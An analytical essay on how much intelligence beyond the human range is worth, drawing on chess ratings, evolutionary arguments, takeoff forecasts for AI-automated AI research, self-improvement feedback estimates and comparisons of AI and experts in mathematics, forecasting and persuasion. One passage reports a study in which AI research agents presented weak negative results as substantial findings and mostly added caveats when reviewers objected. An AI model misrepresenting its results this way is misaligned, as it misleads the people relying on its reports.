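Without a common unit for measuring intelligence, researchers disagree about how much of the possible range people cover. Yudkowsky thinks they occupy a narrow band. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that the human range is wide compared with the space below it, but leaves open how much space there is above. It cites the physicist William Shockley, who found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive.

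Gwern cites a 1935 survey by the psychologist David Wechsler that suggests human abilities span a narrow range. For abilities with natural units, such as running speed, the best of 1,000 people was often only two or three times as good as the worst. The two findings are compatible if a complex achievement depends on several abilities whose effects multiply. A scientist who is 1.6 times as good as a colleague at each of five necessary steps would then produce about ten times as much.

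Another way to measure the width of the human range is by how long machines took to cross it. According to AI Impacts, checkers programs took about 40 years to go from respectable amateur to the level of the best players, and Go programs covered most of the human range in about 25 years. These times suggest that the range is wide, at least for board games, but they are only a rough measure because they also depend on how fast computers improved and how many people worked on the problem.

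### A scale built from results

Chess players have a scale that does not depend on ranking people within a population. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, predicts the result of a game from the difference between two ratings. FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*, from the handbook of the international chess federation, gives this formula as a close approximation to its official tables:

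expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

D is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point. A player rated 400 points above the opponent has an expected score of 1 ÷ 1.1 = 0.909 per game, or ten points from eleven games. With a rating lead of 800, the expected score is 1 ÷ 1.01 = 0.990, or 100 points from 101 games. Each further 400 rating points multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten.

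FIDE (2023) describes the rating scale as arbitrary in its current regulations. The scale has no natural zero, so adding 1,000 to every rating would change nothing, and a player rated 2800 is not twice as good as one rated 1400. But unlike a 15-point difference in IQ, a 400-point difference in rating predicts how two players will score against each other. A computer program can be rated on the same scale if it plays enough rated opponents.

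The formula assumes that advantages multiply. If A scores ten times as much as B, and B scores ten times as much as C, A should score a hundred times as much as C. Real results follow this only roughly. The Polish grandmaster Bartłomiej Macieja argues, in *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of ‘Stealing’ Rating Points*, that the formula consistently underestimates the weaker player when the gap is very large. The official tables favor the stronger player even more than the formula does, treating a lead of more than 735 points as a certain win. ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* gives the example of a grandmaster rated 2650 who plays someone rated 1900. A win adds nothing to the grandmaster's rating, while a draw lowers it by 5 points.

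Some designers of mental tests use a similar formula, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between a person's ability and the question's difficulty. To extend such a scale above human ability, they would need questions that no person can answer and a way to check the answers. Chess provides both because a stronger opponent creates harder problems and the rules determine who has won.

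### Champions and engines

Human chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to about 2800 for a world champion. AI Impacts reports that chess programs took roughly forty years to climb from 1300 to 2800. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and programs have kept improving since.

Groups of enthusiasts now rate the programs, known as engines, by playing them against each other. *CEGT* (Schüle, 2026) contains one list of these ratings, and *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) contains others, including two for variants of chess with shuffled starting positions. The table shows the ratings of the engine Stockfish 18. The last column applies the formula to a person rated 2800.

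| List | Stockfish 18 | Person's expected points in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|
| CEGT, ordinary chess, one processor | 3612 | 9 |
| CCRL, Chess324 variant | 3829 | 3 |
| CCRL, Fischer Random variant | 4093 | 0.6 |

The last column is only a rough guide. The engines' ratings come from games against other engines, so the lists are not firmly tied to the human scale, and the same program's rating varies by almost 500 points between them. But engines are clearly stronger than people and still improving. Stockfish's developers describe version 18 as stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware. They report a gain of up to 46 points over version 17, and Stockfish 19, which Banks's group began to test in September 2026, gains up to 44 more. A lead of 44 points means an expected score of about 56 per cent.

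Beginners and champions are about 2,000 points apart, and the lists put Stockfish 800 to 1,300 points above the champions. By this measure, the gap between the best people and the best engines is already two fifths to two thirds as large as the human range. Chess therefore gives some support to both sides of the dispute about that range, since people differ enormously in skill and the best of them are still far from the top of the scale.

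Chess skill above the human level may have a limit. In 2007, researchers solved checkers and showed that perfect play leads to a draw, so even the most skilled opponent can't beat a program that never makes a mistake. Nobody has solved chess, but if perfect play there also leads to a draw, engines will draw more of their games against each other as they improve, and the rating gaps between them will shrink. The five best engines on the Fischer Random list are within 21 points of each other. They may be equally good, or they may be approaching the point where extra skill hardly affects the result.

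### What more computation adds

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes a common argument for low returns to machine intelligence. The argument is that on most interesting problems in computer science, computing power has to grow exponentially for performance to rise linearly. Whether that counts as a low return depends on how one measures performance.

Suppose an engine gains 60 Elo points each time its computing power doubles. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, which add 600 points. Each 60-point gain multiplies the ratio of the engine's score to its opponent's by 1.41, so four times the computing power doubles that ratio. Returns to computing power therefore diminish steeply when measured in rating points, but much more gently when measured by this ratio.

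Better software has greatly improved chess engines without more hardware. Doggers reports in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that a single release, which added a small neural network, gained 130 Elo points. Stockfish's developers say version 17 analyses games at least six times as fast as version 14 at roughly the same quality. Yudkowsky observes that modern chess programs on a ten-year-old computer beat ten-year-old programs on a modern one.

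He also compares engines with the brain, which by a crude count performs 10^16 elementary operations a second. With that capacity, Kasparov competed with Deep Blue while considering about two moves a second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3.0, was far stronger than Kasparov on 2.8 billion operations a second, over three million times fewer. The ratio is loose because a signal between neurons is not equivalent to a step in a processor, but a gap this large suggests that evolution left the human brain far from efficient at chess.

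More players are a poor substitute for better ones. In 1999 Kasparov won a game against "the World", a crowd of thousands who voted on each move over the internet. Yudkowsky cites the game as an example of how badly human problem-solving scales with the number of people. In chess, at least, the number of minds and their quality are very different inputs, although Kording and Marinescu's model combines them.

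### Skill against a handicap

A handicap shows how far skill can make up for a lack of resources. Stockfish's developers estimated, rather than showed in a match, that version 11 running on four processor cores would equal the human champion even if he had a thousand times as much thinking time. At this level FIDE requires at least 120 minutes per player for a game of 60 moves, so the engine would have about seven seconds for the whole game, or an eighth of a second per move.

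Computers calculate very quickly, so a handicap in pieces is a harder test for them than a handicap in time. In a game at material odds, the stronger player starts without a piece, such as a knight or even a queen. The largest handicap at which that player still scores half the points measures how much material the difference in skill can replace. The rules set an absolute limit, because a player with only a king cannot give checkmate, however skilled. Kording and Marinescu make a similar claim about physical inputs, that intelligence can replace some of a missing input but not all of it.

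Games at odds also make skill look more powerful than it would be in production, because the stronger player makes up for the missing knight mainly through the opponent's mistakes. The managers of a factory that runs short of steel have no such opponent and can only find ways to use less.

### The value of superhuman chess

Anyone can download Stockfish for free, so the market price of the strongest chess play in the world is zero. That price understates its value because the benefit spills over to players, who use it to prepare for games and learn from their errors. Still, the total benefit is probably modest compared with the gap in skill. The result of a chess game has few uses outside chess, and an engine that already finds every serious error in an amateur's game helps that amateur hardly any more when it gains another 44 points. Stronger engines have not put champions out of work, because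 spectators mostly want to watch people compete.

Chess is also a contest, so only relative skill matters. If every player gained 100 rating points, no expected score would change. In some contests a small advantage is worth a great deal. Gwern gives the example of a hedge fund trader who can make a fortune by being right 1 per cent more often than competitors, though perhaps largely at their expense.

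Chess engines therefore refute the argument that returns are low because ability stops near the human maximum. They also don't support the related claim that intelligence has an optimum at about the human level. Their ability is far above any person's, but the extra ability is worth little in chess. In other tasks, the value of superhuman skill depends on the value of better results, which Elo ratings do not measure.

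### Yudkowsky's argument from evolution

Chess engines are superhuman at one narrow skill. For evidence about general intelligence outside the human range, Yudkowsky looks at how human brains evolved. He asks whether a mind that improves its own design gains enough from each improvement to make the next one. He compares this to a nuclear reactor, where the outcome depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. The reaction dies out if that number is below one. In the first reactor it was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes.

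We cannot answer this question from wages, because nobody can buy a larger or faster brain. But evolution improved brains repeatedly, and Yudkowsky finds no sign that the improvements became harder. By his dates, 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, from *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern people. If returns had fallen sharply, the second step should have taken much longer than the first.

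He next cites the size of the human brain, which is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and uses roughly 20 per cent of the body's energy. If a mutation let the brain do the same work with 19 per cent, and further thinking brought little benefit, natural selection would favour a smaller brain, leaving the saved energy for other uses. Human ancestors' brains grew instead, so better designs must have made additional brain tissue more useful. Economists know a similar effect from lighting, where more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on light.

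He also uses two results from the mathematics of evolution. If a mutation raises its carrier's number of surviving offspring by a fraction s, in a population of N individuals:

chance of spreading to everyone = 2s

generations needed = 2 × ln(N) ÷ s

A mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent chance of spreading through a population of 500,000, and needs about 875 generations to do so. With a 0.3 per cent advantage, the chance falls to 0.6 per cent and the time rises to about 8,750 generations. If each improvement to the brain had brought much less benefit than the one before, evolution would soon have almost stopped. The benefit of individual mutations therefore can't have fallen very far on the way to modern humans.

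### Objections to the evolutionary argument

The steady pace could hide decreasing returns if selection for intelligence became stronger. Once people competed mainly through their wits, a larger share of natural selection would have acted on the brain, and this stronger selection could have produced only the same progress as before. Yudkowsky agrees that this probably happened, but replies that the mathematics still sets a minimum benefit for each mutation. That reply is weaker if small differences in intelligence brought large rewards, for example because everyone preferred the cleverest available partner. The number of extra offspring could then have stayed high while the gain in problem-solving fell.

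Reproductive fitness is a poor measure of cognitive ability. Yudkowsky notes that von Neumann had only one child. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern people, which suggests that selection has not recently favoured larger brains. Difficult births could explain this, but extra intelligence could also have become less beneficial at about the present human level. We can't tell from the fossils which explanation is right, and the second would weaken the argument that returns to intelligence continue above the human range.

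Another objection is that people outdo chimpanzees mostly because they share knowledge. Language and writing let discoveries accumulate across millions of people and many generations, and a species can gain that ability only once. Chollet credits civilisation rather than the individual brain, which also implies a one-time gain. Yudkowsky answers that people may have only just gained this ability. They still pass on knowledge slowly, through speech and text, whereas AI systems might copy whole skills from one to another. But he concedes that the first 1 per cent of sharing could be worth more than the remaining 99, in which case better sharing would not repeat the leap from chimpanzees to people.

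The evidence is also subject to a selection effect. Only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to study the question, so evolution may look easier than it was. Yudkowsky relies on a 2012 analysis by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. If evolution had to pass several extremely unlikely steps, then on the planets where it succeeded, those steps should be spaced roughly evenly through the planet's history. The few million years from *Australopithecus* to humans are too short to plausibly contain such a step. The selection effect could therefore hide great difficulty in the evolution of simple animals, but probably not in the last stage, on which Yudkowsky's argument depends.

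Hanson objects to the method. He argues that detailed stories about new mechanisms are easy to invent, so forecasters should rely on quantities with a long record. He counts about four previous jumps in the rate of growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Their timing led him to expect another jump, after which the economy would double in a week to a month, compared with about 15 years now. His forecast does not require minds better than human ones. In his main scenario, computers run large numbers of simulated human brains.

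Yudkowsky replies that different forecasters choose different records and get different answers. He also borrows a criticism that the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976, when the known relation between inflation and unemployment broke down after governments tried to exploit it. The criticism is that a relation can be stable for decades and then shift because the conditions behind it have changed. Yudkowsky thinks the pattern of growth produced by human brains of fixed design would likewise break down once there were minds that could redesign themselves.

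The same criticism applies to the wage gradient. It has the long record that Hanson asks for, but every observation comes from an economy in which the range of human ability hardly changed. Yudkowsky's evidence covers a much larger change in intelligence, but it all lies at or below the human level and measures offspring instead of output. To extend it upwards, he has to assume that improvement does not suddenly become much harder just above the human level. Chess engines passed that level without meeting this obstacle, but chess has fixed rules and an immediate result, and few valuable tasks have both.

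## AI research: forecasts that extend human differences in research skill

AI research is unusual because its product may eventually be able to do the research. Each improvement could then help to produce the next, as in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor, and even a moderate return to ability could compound. In most occupations, returns do not compound this way. For example, a lawyer who is 20 per cent better wins more cases but does not make the next lawyer better.

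The best-known forecast of this process accompanies AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) give a median estimate of about a year to get from AI that codes better than any person to AI that far exceeds people at every cognitive task, if computing power for training does not increase. They acknowledge that the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgment.

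### The gap between median and best researchers

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide AI research into implementing experiments, which is mostly coding, and selecting them, which includes having ideas, setting priorities and interpreting results. They call skill at selection "research taste". *TastyBench*, a project to measure taste in language models, describes it as the "intuitions and good judgment" behind a researcher's open-ended decisions. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to master coding first, because it is easier to check whether a program works than whether an experiment was worth running.

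To find out how much research taste matters, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who work or used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind to compare a version of their company where everyone is as good as its best researcher with one where everyone is as good as its median researcher. The median of eight answers was that the first company would progress 6.25 times as fast as the second. The figure was 3.25 for taste alone, without engineering skill. Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite differences in salary, but AI researchers' pay can differ far more than their skill.

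They then define two milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" is as good as the best human researcher, works 30 times as fast, and runs as 30 copies for every researcher at the company. A "superintelligent AI researcher" has the same speed and number of copies, but is better than the best human by twice the gap between the best and the median. They measure this gap in doublings of skill, so a lead of twice the gap multiplies research progress by 3.25 squared, or about 10.6.

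They describe the effect of each milestone with a progress multiplier, the number of weeks of research without AI help that equal one week with it. For the superhuman researcher they estimate 25. For the superintelligent one:

progress multiplier = 25 × 3.25² ≈ 264

They round this to 250. If the logarithm of research progress rose only half as steeply with skill above the best human, each gap would multiply progress by √3.25 = 1.8. Two gaps would multiply it by 3.25, and the overall multiplier would be 81. The table extends both versions.

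| Gaps above the best human | Progress relative to the best human, assumed slope | Half the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.25 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 10.6 | 3.25 |
| 4 | 112 | 10.6 |
| 6 | 1,180 | 34 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland think selecting better experiments could eventually yield at least a thousandfold gain over the best people. That would require nearly six gaps at the assumed slope, or nearly twelve at half that slope.

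### How the slope affects the speed of the forecast

The time between milestones depends on how much research each gap requires. In one worked case, ten years of human research produce an AI equal to the median researcher, and five more produce one equal to the best. Crossing that gap therefore multiplies the total research required by 1.5. Two more gaps of the same size would multiply it by 1.5² = 2.25, from 15 years to almost 34, so people working without AI would need about 19 more years.

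If the progress multiplier rises exponentially from 25 to 250, those 19 years of work take three and a half months. At half the slope, the multiplier rises only to 81, and the work takes a little over five months. If it stayed at 25, the work would take nine months. Most of the forecast's speed therefore comes from the multiplier of 25, which is reached before any AI exceeds the best human in taste.

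The slope has a larger effect on how long AI research takes to become another ten times as fast. At half the slope, this further speedup takes four gaps (about 61 years of human research) instead of two, and the wait grows from three and a half months to eleven. All these results depend on the 19-year estimate, for which Kokotajlo and Lifland give an 80 per cent range of 2.3 to 380 years.

### Computing power and work that has to wait

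The multiplier of 25 comes mostly from speed and numbers. If researchers work 30 times as fast but the company has no more computers, each has a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of work. An informal poll of AI safety researchers drew six answers, with a median estimate that they would progress at 60 per cent of their current speed with a tenth of their computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 per cent, because work at leading AI companies needs more computing power, and estimated 22 per cent for a thirtieth. (Their formula for this step gives 26 per cent.) Working 30 times as fast, with 22 per cent as much progress per hour of work, multiplies the rate of progress by about 7.

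The figure of 7 is very uncertain. The same calculation gives 14 with the poll's median of 60 per cent, and about 3 with the lowest answer, 20 per cent.

Having 30 times as many researchers speeds up research by another factor of 3, with a range of 1.5 to 6. On this estimate, each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up research by only about 25 per cent. One reason is that many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. If ten experiments each take three days, and researchers need each result to design the next, the series takes at least 30 days however many researchers there are. Extra researchers can still check designs for mistakes, stop failing experiments early and pursue theoretical work that needs few computers.

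Raising everyone to the level of the best researcher multiplies the total by 2.5. Kokotajlo and Lifland then reduce the total to 26 because copies of one system share the same blind spots. The researchers' quality thus contributes much less than their speed and number, in line with Noah Smith's argument that AI need not be cleverer than people to be very valuable. A different method, multiplying a list of separate improvements, gave 417, which Kokotajlo and Lifland set aside because it felt too high.

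Some critics argue that the tasks AI cannot speed up will limit the pace of research. If one such task takes 10 per cent of researchers' time, research can't go more than ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that better research taste avoids this limit, because experiments that are twice as valuable double progress even if every step takes as long as before.

The reply is correct, but it shows how much they expect of taste. If one experiment in ten now yields useful knowledge, perfect selection would increase progress only tenfold, as with drug trials. A thousandfold increase would also require the selected experiments to yield a hundred times as much knowledge as today's successful ones. That would take new ideas for experiments, because choosing better among existing ideas could not produce it.

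### The later model

In December 2025 the group behind AI 2027 replaced that forecast with a new model. In the new model, as in the earlier forecast, research taste is the main source of acceleration once AI has automated coding, because computing power for experiments then limits the benefit of more coding. Only some of the model's parameter values come from data, and AI Futures (2025) describes the rest as intuitive guesses.

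The model assigns the median researcher a research taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 SDs higher, a taste of 3.7. This implies about 50 per cent more progress per SD, a far steeper gradient than the one for wages. Answers from twelve people surveyed for the model implied about the same gain per SD near the top as over the whole range from the median upwards.

The curve conflicts with one argument in the earlier forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland had speculated that if there were a thousand or a million Earths, the best researcher among them might have ten times the taste of anyone alive. On a normal curve, the best person in a population a million times larger than ours would be less than 2 SDs above our best. If taste rises by 50 per cent per SD, that person would be only about twice as good. A tenfold difference would require many more people with extreme taste than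 this curve allows, or a larger gain per SD among people in general than among a company's researchers.

SDs have no settled meaning beyond the human range, but they cancel out in this model. An AI system gains a fixed number of SDs each time effective compute doubles, and each SD multiplies its taste by a fixed amount. Taste therefore doubles a certain number of times, m, for each doubling of effective compute. If someone rescaled the SDs, m would stay the same. With computing power fixed, the model's equations give:

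speed of software progress ∝ (software efficiency)^(m − β)

As in Restrepo's model, β measures how quickly discoveries become harder. If m is larger than β, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before, which AI Futures calls a "taste-only singularity". For example, if β is 1 and m is 1.2, each doubling takes about 13 per cent less time than the last. Halving the slope m to 0.6 turns this acceleration into a slowdown, with each doubling taking 32 per cent more time than the last. With Lifland's choice of parameters, the chance of a taste-only singularity is 38 per cent.

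### Newman's account of skill just above the human level

In *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a GPT-4-era essay in Second Thoughts, Steve Newman explains why productivity might rise steeply with ability. People do a complex task by breaking it into smaller tasks, and those into still smaller ones. A weak programmer may choose a plan with twice as many steps and take twice as long on each, so the project takes four times as long. Large projects have more levels of planning, and the differences multiply at each level.

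He illustrates this with an old puzzle. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other, each at 10 miles an hour, while a fly travels back and forth between them at 15 miles an hour until they meet. One way to find how far the fly travels is to add up its ever shorter trips, which takes five steps and a formula for infinite series. A simpler way is to notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles.

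Newman expects the largest gains in difficult and novel work, which includes parts of AI research. But the field also involves a lot of routine work, so he does not know whether a superintelligent AI would be three times as productive as people or a thousand times. The figure would be nearer three if researchers must do a lot of routine work to get the information they need for the next advance, and nearer a thousand if people regularly miss breakthroughs that their existing data would support.

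This range is about as wide as the one in the table. Newman's lower figure is close to what two gaps add at half the slope, and his upper figure is close to the gain that Kokotajlo and Lifland expect taste to bring eventually. Newman explains why skill might multiply, but he doesn't say how many levels of a research project an AI could improve or by how much.

Newman also considers a possible ceiling. Computers are enormously better than people at multiplying large numbers, but their advantage at chess is much smaller, and the best engine could not beat a champion if it started without its queen. The advantage may shrink as tasks become more complex, because the number of possibilities to consider grows so quickly. He concludes that AI will probably stay just above the human level for years, if not decades.

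### How strong the feedback is now

A forecast of compounding does not have to start from differences between people. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, instead estimate how much each improvement in AI contributes to the next. They call progress self-sustaining if it would accelerate without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power. Their condition is:

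return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The first term is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues set this term at 1 because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the other two terms, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts AI models on a common scale. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, the researchers calculate that each additional point has raised research productivity by about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared.

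Together, these figures mean that doubling efficiency raises research productivity by about 50 per cent. For progress to sustain itself, productivity would have to double as well, which requires a gain of about 15 per cent per point. The feedback is therefore about 60 per cent as strong as it needs to be, though Cunningham and colleagues find that it has been strengthening.

Feedback below the threshold can still raise efficiency substantially. Suppose a company doubles its research effort by hiring people and buying computers. Efficiency eventually doubles relative to where it would have been, which raises research productivity by 50 per cent, then by another 27 per cent, and so on. If these relationships stay the same, efficiency eventually rises more than fivefold, although each round adds less than the one before.

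The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have improved. The table uses four of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list and assumes, as they do, that research inputs triple each year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18 per cent |
| 3 times | 1 | 15 per cent |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13 per cent |
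| 10 times | 2.1 | 7 per cent |

Under the highest estimate, the current 9 per cent already exceeds the threshold. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI says that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding systems grew a hundredfold in six months. The 9 per cent is equally uncertain because it rests on self-reported gains, which range from 1.4 to 2 times in a survey of technical workers to about 4 times at Anthropic.

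Crossing the threshold might bring only a short burst of progress. Some improvements have a low upper limit. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. AI may also improve only one part of the training process while another part limits overall progress. If two processes each use half of the computing power and AI reduces one's use to zero, overall efficiency only doubles.

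Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help with AI research, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. AI could rapidly get better at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without improving as quickly at other work. Strong returns in AI research would be weak evidence of the returns to intelligence in the rest of the economy.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a very similar threshold from a different model. It adds that rapid progress does not prove AI has crossed the threshold, since heavy spending on computers can make capabilities rise quickly even when the feedback is weak. AI can also cross it without rapid progress, because delays can hide strong feedback for some time.

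### Agents with a real research question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the skills that the taste forecasts depend on. They gave agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results as conference reviewers.

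The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like those of the original authors, but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that.

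More computing power would probably not have helped, because both agents spent less than half of their model budget. AI reviewers rejected their drafts through dozens of rounds of revision and raised many of the problems that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

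Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. The study is still good evidence that coding and research taste are separate skills, and that agents' taste in mid-2026 was well below a good human researcher's. It cannot show how much research would speed up if AI taste exceeded that of the best people.

The study also suggests that judging research is easier than doing it well. In Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, a model chooses the better of two proposals for AI safety research in each of 92 comparisons. The correct answers come from experienced researchers, and other researchers agree with them an estimated 77 per cent of the time. A model could do well on this test and still fail as the agents did, by recognising a weak design without replacing it. The test also cannot measure taste beyond the human level,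 because a model that judged better than the experts would lose points wherever it disagreed with them.

### Whether the evidence is firmer than wages

The taste forecasts are more relevant than the wage gradient because they concern research progress instead of pay and look at people near the top of the relevant occupation. But the evidence for their slope is much weaker. Wage studies record what thousands of people earned, while the 3.25 is the median guess of eight acquaintances about two hypothetical companies. Both methods estimate the value of superhuman ability by extending the human trend past the best human, so the taste estimate is no firmer there than the wage estimate.

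The feedback estimate has a better foundation because it comes from AI systems as they improve. It doesn't depend on the choice of capability scale. If the index had steps half as large, each doubling of efficiency would add twice as many points, but each point would raise productivity half as much. The estimate also requires only the effect of the next improvement, whereas the taste forecasts require the effect of ability several gaps beyond anyone alive.

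The current data are weak, but AI companies could improve them. Cunningham and colleagues propose a randomised trial to measure how much a more capable model raises researchers' productivity. Companies could also give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, to see how far one can replace the other. That would be expensive with human researchers, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead, or asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

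## Mathematics, software and forecasting: what AI above human level has been worth so far

Nobody can yet observe what a superhuman AI researcher would be worth, because AI agents still fall short of good human researchers. But AI systems already outperform the best people at some other tasks, so we can compare their ability with what it has produced. In 2026, it seemed to have produced little relative to its level. Noahpinion reports that an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. Yet productivity growth was decent but unremarkable, and most people worked much as before. One possible explanation is that ability has a ceiling, so machines can't get far ahead of people at most tasks that matter.

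### Two arguments for a ceiling

In a series of posts in March 2026, Chollet called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compared raising it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, since a ball that is almost perfectly round can't get much rounder. He thinks clever people are close to the bound but have not reached it.

Such a bound matters more the closer people are to it. Suppose no possible mind could learn a certain rule from fewer than 100 examples. If a clever person needs 120, a machine can save at most 20. If the person needs 10,000, a machine could save as many as 9,900. The distance may differ between tasks, and in chess it turned out to be large. *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, a blog post replying to Chollet, accepts that returns diminish near an optimum but rejects the comparison with a ball.

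Smith had suggested something similar a year earlier. He thought people might be close to the theoretical maximum at a few things, such as finding patterns in sparse data and putting them into words. He wrote that the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics, but would sound like any fairly clever person when discussing where to have lunch. AI might surpass Tao at mathematics without ever giving much better advice than he would about where to eat.

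Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that many tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning error that even the best forecaster cannot remove because the events are partly random. They think trained people are already close to that limit in many areas, and that few real tasks resemble chess, where human limitations leave machines much room to do better.

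Narayanan and Kapoor also made the testable prediction that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and especially when they have simple automated tools. They predict the same for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". A reader's comment on their website, AI Snake Oil, quotes the prediction in full.

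### Mathematics

Irreducible error hardly matters in mathematics, because chance plays no part in whether a proof is valid. Mathematics is therefore a better test of Chollet's ceiling than of Narayanan and Kapoor's.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial functions that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. It states that if such a function's Jacobian determinant, which measures how the function stretches space at each point, is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial function can reverse the first. Smith reports that Tao used AI to help him understand the disproof. Around the same time, AI solved an important problem in quantum cryptography. Smith describes the open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős as "almost child's play" for the best models.

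These results show that AI can do mathematics that people had not managed, but not how much better it is at each step. An AI system can make far more attempts than a person, and a problem may stay open for decades because few people try the right approach, so we can't tell from a solution alone whether it took greater intelligence or more attempts.

The economic value of the results is also hard to measure. Mathematicians publish their theorems for anyone to use, and many theorems have no application for decades, if ever. Smith doesn't expect large numbers of mathematicians to lose their jobs, partly because people will still want to understand the results and choose which questions to ask. If even Tao needs help to follow a disproof, human understanding may come to limit how fast the field can use AI's discoveries.

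### Forecasting

Elections do involve chance, which limits how accurate any forecaster can be. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose that in each of many elections the leading candidate has a 70 per cent chance of winning. The best possible forecaster says 70 per cent every time and still scores:

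0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

A person who always forecasts 60 per cent scores 0.22. The best possible machine would improve on that by less than 5 per cent. This is the situation Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

But the 0.21 is a limit only for forecasters who can't tell which candidates have better chances. Suppose reading polls and local news more closely shows that two thirds of the candidates have a 95 per cent chance and the rest have 20 per cent. The average is still 70 per cent, but the best possible score falls to 0.085. Much of what looked like chance was due to missing information, and AI can read far more than any team of forecasters.

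Some uncertainty is harder to remove. Clifford Sosin, whom Smith quotes, argues that a smarter reasoner fills the gaps between known facts but produces no new ones. Smith adds that in chaotic systems, tiny measurement errors grow into huge forecast errors. If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise extend a forecast by only about 20 days.

A small gain in accuracy can be worth a lot to the person who has it. In the 70 per cent elections, a bet that pays $1 if the leader wins would cost 60 cents if the market shared the less accurate forecaster's view. A buyer who knew the true odds would expect to earn 17 per cent, although the two forecasters' Brier scores differ by only 0.01. But the buyer's profit comes from the seller, so most of this return is private.

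A difference of 0.01 is also hard to detect. The expected advantage would reach twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions, so luck could easily decide a 50-question tournament. Smith wrote in the earlier post that AI had become much better at forecasting over the previous year. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, treats their predictions on forecasting and persuasion as refuted or about to be. A convincing refutation on forecasting would need hundreds of questions and an opposing team of trained people with their own tools, since that is the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor chose. Narayanan and Kapoor would also have to say how large a lead counts as meaningful.

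### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is much better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a person or an AI who argued for it, without being told which, and rated it again. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

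| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average.

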